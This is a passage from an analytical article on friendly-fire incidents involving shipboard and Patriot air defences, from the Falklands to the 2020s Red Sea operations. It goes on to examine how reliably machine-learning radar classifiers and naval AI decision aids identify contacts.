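The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that he had little idea of what was happening, that his team could not help him, and that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. But they found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency.

In the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty had put more weight on what the crew told Captain Rogers and found that he acted prudently. The two verdicts are hard to compare because the Gettysburg report's reasoning is partly blacked out. The facts also differed, since Rogers had several reports that pointed to an attack, while the known evidence against the Super Hornets consisted largely of things the Gettysburg's crew did not see.

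Hodges's departure from Gettysburg appears to have been an ordinary handover rather than a dismissal, though press accounts differ. The Washington Times says that he left after a standard two-year tour. Air Force Times writes that he was "relieved" in January 2025, but the Navy also uses that word when an officer hands over a ship at the normal end of a tour. In its summary, the Navy states that it removed Truman's captain after a later collision because it had lost confidence in him, but it makes no such statement about Hodges. The Navy may still have disciplined Hodges in other ways. A senior officer told reporters that the service had acted against everyone involved but refused to give details.

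Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also accepted responsibility. He wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions and back each other up.

### A fault that other ships shared

The IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg. A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that it concerned how IFF worked with other systems and was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in Aegis.

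More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea, so a fault common among them cannot by itself explain why this cruiser fired on its own side's jets. The missed planning, the change of watch and the belief that the jets had landed must account for much of the difference. The other crews avoided such an accident, but that does not show that their IFF was adequate. As long as a ship's other evidence is good, a missing reply does little harm, and the crew may not learn how much they depend on it.

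### The frigate Hessen

Hessen's crew had more time and made more inquiries. The frigate had come to the Red Sea for Operation Aspides, a defensive European Union mission to protect merchant ships. The German parliament approved the deployment on 23 February 2024. Three days later, according to Stenzel and Posey, the frigate detected a drone approaching its area while at least 15 merchant ships were nearby.

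A US defence official told Sprenger, who covered the incident for Defense News, that it happened on 27 February. The earlier date fits the sequence of events better. Stenzel and Posey report that the frigate hit two Houthi drones the day after its failed shots, and the German defence minister was already discussing both events on 27 February.

The unidentified drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, and it sent no IFF reply. According to the German report that Sprenger cites, its transponder was off. The frigate's crew asked allied units and headquarters whether the drone was theirs. They contacted Task Force 153, the American-led naval command in Bahrain, directly rather than through the flagship of their own European mission. The task force's answer led them to conclude that the drone was hostile, and their captain decided to fire.

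Stenzel and Posey suggest that the task force may have given the wrong answer because it didn't know about the drone, or because the mission was secret and it couldn't tell the Germans. The command structure made either problem more likely. European and American-led naval missions overlapped in the area, and some countries controlled their own ships and aircraft from their national capitals. A headquarters could therefore honestly say that it knew of no friendly drone there, even if its list of friendly aircraft was incomplete.

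Secrecy would also link the two pieces of evidence against the drone. Suppose one friendly drone in ten is on a secret mission, with its transponder off and its flight missing from the list that allies can consult. Among the rest, suppose 5 percent fail to reply and 5 percent are missing from the list, independently of each other. A hostile drone never replies and is never on the list.

A friendly drone then has a 14.5 percent chance of not replying and the same chance of not being on the list. Both are true of 10.2 percent of friendly drones, nearly all of them on secret flights, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a hostile drone is only about 10. Multiplying the two chances as if they were independent gives 2.1 percent and a ratio of about 48. If there is one hostile drone for every four friendly ones, the probability that the contact is hostile is 71 percent, but the mistaken calculation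 gives 92 percent. The figures are invented, but asking allies would provide weaker evidence than it seemed to whenever a drone failed to reply for the same reason that no ally claimed it.

The chief of the German Navy defended the crew, calling their actions a "textbook solution" and saying that he would have done the same. This is persuasive as a judgment of the crew, because they noticed that the drone had not replied, asked those who should have known about it, and fired only after the answer suggested that it was hostile. Firing by mistake also risked less harm than in the other cases, because nobody was aboard the drone, while all the ships it might have attacked had crews.

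The chief's argument is weaker as a defence of the procedure. A Reaper cruises at 170 to 200 miles an hour and takes about 19 minutes to cover 100 kilometres even at the higher speed, so there may well have been time for another inquiry. The drone was also flying parallel to the frigate when the crew fired, which is less threatening than a direct approach, though it could still have turned towards any of the merchant ships. If the procedure allows a crew to treat an incomplete allied list as proof that a drone is not friendly, crews who follow it correctly will sometimes fire on friendly aircraft.

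Stenzel and Posey explain that more modern sensor systems compare a contact's electromagnetic signature with a database and might have recognised the drone as a Reaper without any transponder signal. The German Navy had been trying to fill this gap in its sensors since 2006. It awarded a contract for a new long-range radar in 2021, but the work will not be finished before 2027.

The Reaper survived because of an unrelated technical fault and continued its mission undamaged. The German command did not explain the fault but said that the frigate's technicians later corrected it. Stenzel and Posey think the problem probably lay in the missile-guidance radar, which was optimised for much faster targets. The next day, the crew shot down the two Houthi drones with the ship's gun and short-range missiles.

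## Where else has an automated defence fired on the wrong object?

The published accounts of the Gettysburg shooting do not establish whether the computer or the crew first mistook the jets for missiles, but investigators of some other accidents could trace the first mistake more closely. The clearest example of a computer mislabelling a friendly aircraft happened on land in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets.

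### A Tornado that met the criteria

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado, a friendly jet, began its descent to land. The battery's computer labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The computer had applied its criteria correctly. They included the contact's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, and were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they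 should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer. This did little to confirm the computer's label, because the label was already based partly on the same aircraft's failure to reply.

The Tornado's ground crew had tested its IFF before engine start and found it working. The board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the aircrew could not follow them unless they knew theirs had failed.

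The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted query, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete loss of power in the Tornado's transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic.

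The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have put their own lives at risk if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

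American and British officials explained the accident differently. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the broad criteria and the rules of engagement along with the transponder. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But some transponders will inevitably fail in a large air campaign. If one flight in a thousand had an undetected failure, 41,000 flights would include 41 in which a friendly aircraft couldn't reply. The failed transponder put this Tornado in danger when others weren't, but only because the criteria were broad enough to match an aircraft coming in to land.

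### Two batteries that agreed

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, as it returned to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the investigation summary that Central Command released 20 months later.

A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also took the jet for a missile, and its crew decided that they and the unit they were defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

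The crews were right that they were all detecting the same object, but their agreement was weak evidence that it was a missile. Suppose a battery recognises 95 percent of missiles and mistakes one jet in a thousand for a missile. Suppose also that a second battery will repeat the first one's mistake about a jet eight times in ten, because both detect the same flight path and neither receives an IFF reply. The starting odds come from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, which counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights over the whole campaign.

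| Evidence | Probability that the contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.02% |
| One battery reports a missile | 17% |
| Two batteries do, and the crews treat the reports as independent | 99.5% |
| Two batteries do, allowing for the shared cause | 20% |

The error rates are invented, but their exact values have little effect on the difference between the last two rows. The second report should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

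It is less clear why the jet looked like a missile. Central Command's summary did not explain it, according to The Washington Post. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation, raised the possibility that chronic faults in the Patriot system had contributed. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public archive, quotes a CBS report that Patriot operators were seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles and that sometimes did not exist. A false track of this kind could have led the crews to fire at White's jet. But this reporting is about the system in general, and the published findings do not establish that the computer created a false track that day. The Defense Science Board confirms only that the aircraft in one of the two shootdowns had been classified as a ballistic missile.

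### What the Defense Science Board found

The panel judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight successes and a ninth probable one. The panel also identified three shortfalls behind the attacks on friendly forces:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
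- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not routinely share tracks and match them with one another. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

The panel noted that even very rare failures could cause accidents on this scale. If each of about 60 Patriot units could have observed each of the 41,000 flights, there would have been 2.46 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistakes. The real number of chances was lower because not every flight came within range of every unit, but the panel still put it in the millions.

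The panel recommended more oversight and control by operators. That does not follow directly from the accidents, because people had approved both shots. The operators who fired on the Tornado had a minute to overrule the computer, and they used part of it to repeat a test the computer had already made. More control would have helped them only if they had also had better information, or training that gave them a reason to doubt the computer's label.

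In a third incident, a pilot made the same kind of mistake about a battery. The pilot of an American F-16 received an alert that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, according to the article in the AI Incident Database.

Patriot is the best-documented case of a machine itself mislabelling a target, partly because two governments had reason to investigate. The British board could examine the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder and read statements by American witnesses, and the Defense Science Board then studied the whole campaign. Neither of the main naval cases is as clear an example, because Aegis tracked the airliner correctly in 1988 and the Gettysburg report is heavily redacted. The Patriot record also has gaps, since the panel's full report is classified and Central Command released only a summary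 about White's death.

The comparison with warships has limits. A Patriot battery in 2003 mainly guarded against ballistic missiles and had no assigned role in defence against aircraft, whereas an Aegis ship has to sort all the traffic around it. But a ship's crew also depends on classification rules, IFF and data links, and can fail in each of the ways the Patriot crews did.

### Automatic guns and the wrong target

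Because the Phalanx gun tests only an object's motion, it can hit the wrong thing without having misidentified anything.

Before dawn on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British warships off Kuwait. One fell into the sea soon after launch. The other flew at 605 knots towards the battleship USS Missouri until the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the US Naval History and Heritage Command's history of a frigate in the group.

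GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, describes an episode missing from the ship's history. Missouri had launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri was two to three miles away in the line of fire, and its former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck it. Most bounced off. One went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

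The Pentagon account attributes the burst to a malfunction but gives no cause. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass the gun's speed test, which supports that explanation. But newly launched chaff moves faster, so the gun may have worked as designed and still fired at something its designers did not want it to shoot. Either way, nobody had to approve the burst. The accident also shows that the gun's short effective range protects friendly forces less than it seems to, because its bullets travel well past the distance at which it can hit a missile.

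Five years later, on 4 June 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri hit an American A-6E Intruder instead of the target the aircraft was towing. The ship was taking part in the RIMPAC naval exercise in the Pacific. Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, reports that both aviators survived without serious injury and that the destroyer's crew picked them up.

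An Associated Press report the next day quoted a Japanese navy official who suggested that a mechanical problem might have been the cause (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996)). Japan's naval chief later ruled that out (Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*). In October, Japanese investigators blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)).

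The exercise left little room for error. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, puts the Intruder at 340 knots with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target would pass any given point only 31 to 34 seconds after the aircraft. If the crew let the gun engage before the Intruder was clear, the gun would face a large aircraft ahead of a target 18 centimetres in diameter. The aircraft's main protection was the crew's timing, because Phalanx has no way to prioritise the target over the aircraft.

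### An attack that may not have happened

By 15 October 2016, the US government had confirmed two attempts to hit the destroyer USS Mason with cruise missiles off Yemen, and American forces had destroyed radar sites ashore in response. That day, Mason's crew detected what seemed to be another missile and fired interceptors, and the head of the US Navy told reporters that the ship appeared to have come under attack again.

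Military Times' *False alarm may have triggered U.S. Navy warship's missile defense system* (2016) reported that, three days later, defence officials said the warning might have been a false alarm. A Pentagon spokesman called the commander's decision to fire "appropriate" but said nobody had confirmed an incoming missile. *3rd Missile Attack on Destroyer May Have Been False Alarm* (2016) reported that the Navy was still reviewing the data on 19 October and that it was not clear what could have set off a false alarm.

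Early reports had been more definite. CSIS's *USS Mason Attacked Again by Houthi Cruise Missiles* (2016) relays an initial account that one missile was intercepted and another fell into the sea, with a warning that this needed confirmation. If there was no missile, the ship may have fired at a false track that then vanished, which would look to the crew much like a successful interception. Such an error can be recorded as a success unless somebody compares the ship's data with other evidence.

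Firing at nothing hurt nobody, but it used up interceptors that the crew might have needed. It also came just after the United States had bombed Yemen in response to real attacks. The Pentagon spokesman said that officials were "not ready to call it an 'attack'", which kept a possible false detection from being treated as grounds for another strike.

### Two contacts in the Falklands War

In two incidents in 1982, when Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands, people misjudged real aircraft on their radars. On the night of 6 June, the British destroyer HMS Cardiff was waiting to intercept Argentine aircraft flying to the islands' capital, Stanley. The crew detected an aircraft, judged from its course and speed that it was Argentine, and shot it down with a Sea Dart missile. It was a British Army Gazelle helicopter, and all four soldiers aboard died.

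The British board of inquiry traced the accident mainly to poor communication. The army had not told the navy about the flight, and the navy had not told the army where Cardiff was waiting. The helicopter's IFF was switched off because it interfered with the army's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. Cardiff's crew therefore had a real aircraft on the radar and almost nothing to show whose it was. They knew of Argentine flights in the area but not of British ones, so they probably began by greatly overestimating the chance that the contact was hostile.

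Six weeks earlier, another British crew had come close to shooting down an airliner. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group as it sailed south, describes the incident in his memoir, *One Hundred Days* (1992). An Argentine Boeing 707 had been shadowing his ships, and he had obtained permission to shoot it down. When another large aircraft approached at high altitude, the British prepared to fire. Woodward asked whether any airline route crossed the area, and his staff found that the contact was on a direct line between Durban and Rio de Janeiro. He ordered the ships to hold fire. A Sea Harrier pilot then went to look and found a Brazilian airliner.

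The same kind of check, comparing a contact with known airline routes, failed aboard Vincennes, but it was more informative in the South Atlantic. If an airliner is always on a known route, and a shadowing aircraft over the open ocean is on one by chance one time in twenty, a match divides the odds that the contact is hostile by 20. In the Persian Gulf, where airways covered at least half of the navigable water, a match on position alone would have divided those odds by about two at most.

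### Why these cases do not give an error rate

| Case | First error | Check that failed or worked | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Cardiff, 1982 | The crew took a British helicopter for an Argentine aircraft | Failed: IFF was off, and army and navy had not shared their plans | 4 |
| Brazilian airliner, 1982 | The British took it for an Argentine reconnaissance aircraft | Worked: staff compared its track with airline routes | 0 |
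| USS Jarrett, 1991 | The gun fired at chaff, reportedly because of a malfunction | None: automatic mode required no approval | 0 |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Errors by officers led the gun to engage the towing aircraft | Failed: the officers' control of the gun | 0 |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria gave the jet a missile's label | Failed: the IFF query repeated a test already made | 2 |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A battery took the jet for a missile; the cause is unpublished | Failed: a second battery made the same mistake | 1 |
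| USS Mason, 2016 | Possibly a detection of a missile that did not exist | Worked afterwards: officials reviewed the data before calling it an attack | 0 |

Calculating an error rate requires a count of the occasions on which an error could have happened, and for most of these cases nobody has published one. The Patriot campaign is the exception, though its rate depends on what one counts. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, but as a share of possible observations it is about one in a million. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, Patriot crews fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 percent of those targets were friendly. A crew about to fire should care more about that percentage than about the risk per flight, which would matter most to a pilot.

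Two shootdowns are also too few to measure a rate precisely. If shootdowns occur at random, two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 flights and one in 5,700. That range applies only to Patriot in 2003, with its poor IFF and incomplete communications.

The list is not a fair sample of mistakes either. Accidents that kill people usually lead to inquiries, while a shot at nothing, or one that a crew nearly took, may leave no public record. Woodward chose to write about the airliner. The burst that hit Missouri appears in a Pentagon study because investigators were tracing soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium ammunition. The British government took four years to acknowledge that Cardiff had shot down the Gazelle.

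Recent cases may be impossible to classify for some time. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. Central Command's first statement did not explain how the Kuwaitis had identified the jets, so readers could not tell from it whether a machine or a person was at fault.

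Every case in the table is a false positive or a suspected one. A crew that never fired would avoid all such errors but could lose ships to real attacks, which the table does not record. Comparing two defences requires knowing how many real attackers each stopped as well as how many friendly or harmless objects it fired on.

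## Does machine learning identify contacts more reliably?

The Patriot computer that classified a Tornado as a missile in 2003 applied criteria that people had written too broadly. In machine learning, a computer derives its own criteria from labelled examples, such as thousands of radar recordings of known aircraft. The resulting classifiers can recognise types of object very well in tests that resemble the training data, but they make more mistakes in tests that don't. There is little public evidence of how they perform on warships.

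### What the classifier receives

A learned radar classifier can use up to four kinds of measurement. The easiest to obtain is the flight path, meaning the track's height, speed, climb, acceleration and turns. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) divides the flight path into one-second segments and revises the classification after each. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first five points of a track to distinguish drones from birds.

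Radar also measures the strength of the echo. Larger objects usually return stronger echoes, but shape and viewing angle also affect the strength. Small drones return echoes about as strong as those of birds, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026).

A radar with fine enough resolution can separate the echoes from an aircraft's nose, wings and tail. The strength of the echo at each distance along the radar's line of sight is called a range profile. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) shows how much the profile depends on the viewing angle. If we ignore width, a 200-metre ship seen 60 degrees off its bow covers about 100 metres of range, the same as a 100-metre ship seen bow-on, so different objects can have similar profiles. A classifier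 that identifies objects from their profiles does better if it also receives the viewing angle, which a computer can estimate from the object's track.

The fourth measurement comes from moving parts. An approaching object raises the frequency of its echo and a receding one lowers it. The blades of a propeller, rotor or jet engine add smaller shifts of their own as they turn, an effect called micro-Doppler. Karahan and Şanlıöz (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive*, give the formula:

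f = 2v / λ

Here v is the blade's speed towards the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so a blade tip approaching at 90 metres per second raises the frequency by 6,000 hertz. As the tip swings away, it lowers the frequency by the same amount. In half a second, a radar can observe about four wing beats of a bird but at least 80 rotor cycles of a drone, according to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*. The method requires a strong echo and a long observation of one object, but a ship's radar has to divide its time among many objects.

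### From scores to probabilities

Many learned classifiers are neural networks. A network multiplies the measurements by adjustable weights, combines the results over several layers and produces one score for each class. During training, the computer adjusts the weights until the correct class usually gets the highest score. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class) = e^(score of that class) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

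These probabilities always add up to 1, even when the object fits none of the classes well. Suppose engineers have trained a network on only three classes, and it receives measurements first from a fighter and then from an airliner. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Missile | Drone | Fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fighter | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Scores for an airliner | −5 | −2 | 1 |
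| Probability in both cases | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The airliner scores six points lower than the fighter in every class, but the formula depends only on the differences between an object's class scores, so both get the same probabilities. The 95 percent means that if the object is a missile, a drone or a fighter, it is probably a fighter. An operator who sees "fighter, 95%" may not realise that the figure assumes the object is one of those three.

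Real training sets can be just as narrow. *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition* (2020) describes a widely used set of measured range profiles that covers three aircraft: a Yak-42 airliner, a small Cessna jet and an An-26 propeller transport. A classifier trained on it alone would have to classify an F-14 as one of those three.

### What an "unknown" class leaves to the crew

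One remedy is to add airliners to the list. Recordings of them are easy to collect because they fly every day and broadcast their identity. But no list covers every business jet, balloon and new weapon, so engineers also have the system label an object "unknown" when it is too unlike the training examples. *SAR Target Recognition with Limited Training Samples in Open Set Conditions* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem open set recognition.

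Someone has to decide how different a contact must be from the known types before the system classifies it as unknown. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) explains that there is often no formula for this threshold, and that setting it properly would require testing every possible unknown object.

Suppose the three-class system is given 200 airliners, 20 contacts of types it was built to recognise and 2 missiles of a new type. It labels as "unknown" 90 percent of the airliners and new missiles, and 5 percent of the familiar types. About 180 airliners are then labelled "unknown", but the other 20 get military labels, as do 19 of the familiar contacts. About half of the military labels are therefore wrong.

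The crew also has about 183 contacts labelled "unknown", which probably include both new missiles. It may miss the missiles if it treats these contacts as harmless, or fire on an airliner if it treats them as hostile, so it has to go back to IFF, radio calls and timetables to identify them.

An "unknown" flag can be a poor guide to whether a network's classification is wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle, with heavy random noise added, then checked whether the networks misclassified the images that a detector flagged as unfamiliar. In the four networks they examined closely, the detector flagged 48 to 92 percent of the simulated images without added noise, yet the networks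 classified 91 to 99 percent of those images correctly. It flagged only 16 to 32 percent of the real images, of which the networks classified 69 to 87 percent correctly.

All four networks made more mistakes on the real images that the detector flagged than on the rest, so the flag had some value. But they still misclassified 8 to 24 percent of the images that the detector passed as familiar. The detector flagged every photograph of a small object and every image of pure noise, but an airliner would be a harder test because it resembles a fighter much more closely than a photograph resembles a radar image.

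### What recent tests found

Reported accuracies vary widely, partly because the tasks differ. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) also includes the effects of jamming in which an opponent records pieces of the radar's pulse and sends them back.

| Study | Contacts in the test | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutia and colleagues | Simulated aircraft and missiles | 8 | 88% correct |
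| Tong and colleagues | Real tracks from a military counter-drone radar | 2: drone and bird | 80% of drones found; 3.15% of birds called drones |
| Brient and colleagues | Real range profiles of ships, with estimated viewing angles | 93 or 100 individual ships | 67–77% correct from one profile; 87–97% from a sequence |
| *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* | Real profiles of airliners, with jamming added | 5 | 97% correct under familiar jamming; 89% under new jamming |
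| The same study | Simulated military aircraft, with jamming added | 6 | 97% and 84% |
| Karahan and Şanlıöz | Real recordings of rotors, a quadcopter and a mechanical bird | 6 | 98% or 89% correct, depending on how they chose the test images |

These tests mainly compare learned methods with one another, so they do not show whether a classifier would identify the same contacts more reliably than a trained crew or an existing combat system.

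Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives into one figure. Tong and colleagues report them separately, which makes their result more useful to a crew. Their network missed a fifth of the drones. It classified only about one bird in 32 as a drone, but because birds far outnumbered drones, 36 percent of its drone alarms were false.

In *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a classifier using micro-Doppler recognised about 99 percent of birds when the signal was strong, but it was right only about 63 percent of the time at distinguishing three types of drone. A crew often needs to tell drone types apart, because one type may be the enemy's and another its own.

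The results of simulated tests depend on how realistic the simulation is. Bhutia and colleagues gave their airliners speeds of 75 to 105 metres per second (about 146 to 204 knots), which is typical of an airliner near landing. Iran Air Flight 655 was flying at up to 385 knots before the missiles hit. In the simulation, only fighters and helicopters had speed ranges that included 385 knots. A classifier trained on the simulated flights might therefore be less likely to identify Flight 655 as an airliner because of its speed.

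### Few attacks and changed conditions

Researchers often use simulated data because attacks are rare and navies keep their recordings secret. A classifier that labeled all 331 Iraqi missions up to and including the attack on USS Stark as harmless would have been 99.7 percent accurate, but it would have missed the attack.

Engineers can generate artificial examples, as Tong and colleagues did to make up for a shortage of drone tracks. They can also match real echoes against a simulated library. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* (López-Rodríguez, Escot-Bocanegra and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this method with aircraft. But a network can learn details that exist only in the simulation. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated images without added noise, the networks correctly identified only 11 to 26 percent of a set of real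 images. Adding heavy noise to the training images raised this to between 73 and 92 percent. These higher figures somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the noise level to suit those same real images.

A test can also be too similar to the training data. Radar images made moments apart may be nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the classifier is tested on almost the same image it was trained on. Karahan and Şanlıöz first divided an archive of 4,849 images at random, then trained on earlier files in each class and tested on later ones. The error rate rose from 2.3 to 11.4 percent. They could not establish what the file order reflected, so the increase is a reason for caution about results from this archive, but the second figure does not predict performance at sea.

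Viewing angle can matter even more. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On 114 real images taken from a higher angle than the training images, the networks' average accuracy was 54 percent, but individual networks ranged from about 10 to 96 percent. A navy that tested one network only from a familiar angle could not tell how accurate it would be from a higher one.

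At sea, waves and rain add echoes, and layers of humid air change how far signals travel. The published tests only approximate these conditions. When Bhutia and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to their measurements, accuracy fell from 87 to 73 percent at the highest level. Random noise is easier to simulate than echoes from a rough sea, which can form patterns that look like a low, slow object.

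### Confident and wrong

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the contacts it calls missiles with 95 percent probability, about 95 in 100 should be missiles. Suppose only 80 are. A crew that would fire on a possible airliner only above the 91 percent threshold calculated earlier would fire at all 100 and hit 20 harmless objects. It would have held fire if it had known the true probability was 80 percent.

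Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing every score by a constant before calculating the probabilities. In the earlier example, dividing by two lowers the probability of "fighter" from 95 to 79 percent. However, this calibration does not change the order of the classes, and it cannot add a missing class such as the airliner.

The mix of training examples also affects the probabilities. Bhutia and colleagues used 500 flights of each type, as if missiles were as common as airliners. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of fighters and airliners gives a contact a 95 percent chance of being a fighter, but airliners are actually 100 times as common, the corrected probability is about 16 percent.

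Checking a classifier's calibration requires verified cases from the conditions in which the crew will use it. If the classifier assigns 98 percent confidence to its alerts but only 90 percent are correct, 50 alerts will contain about five errors instead of one. Testers could notice that difference in an exercise, but a ship may never face 50 real missiles, and a classifier that is well calibrated in an exercise may not stay so once an enemy uses a new weapon or jammer.

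### AI aids on warships

Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* describes two AI aids that the British destroyer HMS Dragon and frigate HMS Lancaster tried during an exercise off Scotland in May 2021. Startle, made by the company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave operators recommendations and alerts. Sycoiea, made by CGI, ranked threats and assigned weapons to them.

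A government press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, presented the trial as the Royal Navy's first use of AI at sea. But an officer aboard Lancaster told the Royal Navy (2021) that there had been earlier experiments with AI, though none against live missiles. He called the aids' performance "truly impressive". His impression is evidence that they could run on a warship and help with a missile the crew expected, but it does not show how often they would raise an alarm over an airliner on an ordinary day.

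Eckstein (2023) reported in *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* that the US Navy was developing decision aids for a planned Integrated Combat System. In February 2026, the Navy's most senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey". FedTech reported in *WEST 2026* (2026) that the Navy was still piloting AI tools for decision support and for monitoring activity at sea.

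Two days later, Navy Secretary John Phelan promoted a Data Edge Collection Kit that he said "turns ships into learning systems" (FedTech). The kit's supplier, Applied Intuition, says the prototype collected thousands of hours of camera and sensor data for training but ran no production AI aboard the ships.

On 22 October 2026, Applied Intuition announced a contract to install a working system on five destroyers. The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* says the system will combine cameras and infrared sensors, classify what they detect and warn the bridge about vessels on dangerous courses. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) also describes it as vessel detection. Because the system does not identify aircraft by radar, it would not have corrected the mistakes aboard Vincennes or Gettysburg.

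The claims for this system come mostly from the company, and one of its managers called the earlier equipment "massively successful". Hours of recordings measure how much data a supplier has, not how often its classifier is wrong. Rainey and colleagues, and Karahan and Şanlıöz, provide better evidence about reliability because they set out to find where classifiers fail. However, they studied public image sets, not the products going to sea.

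Other American projects concern different sensors and targets. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy tested AI sonar against submarines in the 2026 RIMPAC exercise. In September, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that can identify space and missile threats, explaining that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep threat models current (quoted in Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

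A crew also needs an aid that keeps working in combat. In CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, John Babick asks whether shipboard AI will work when the satellite link drops. Applied Intuition plans to send updated models to ships over the air, so a ship that loses contact could have an old model when an enemy introduces a new weapon.

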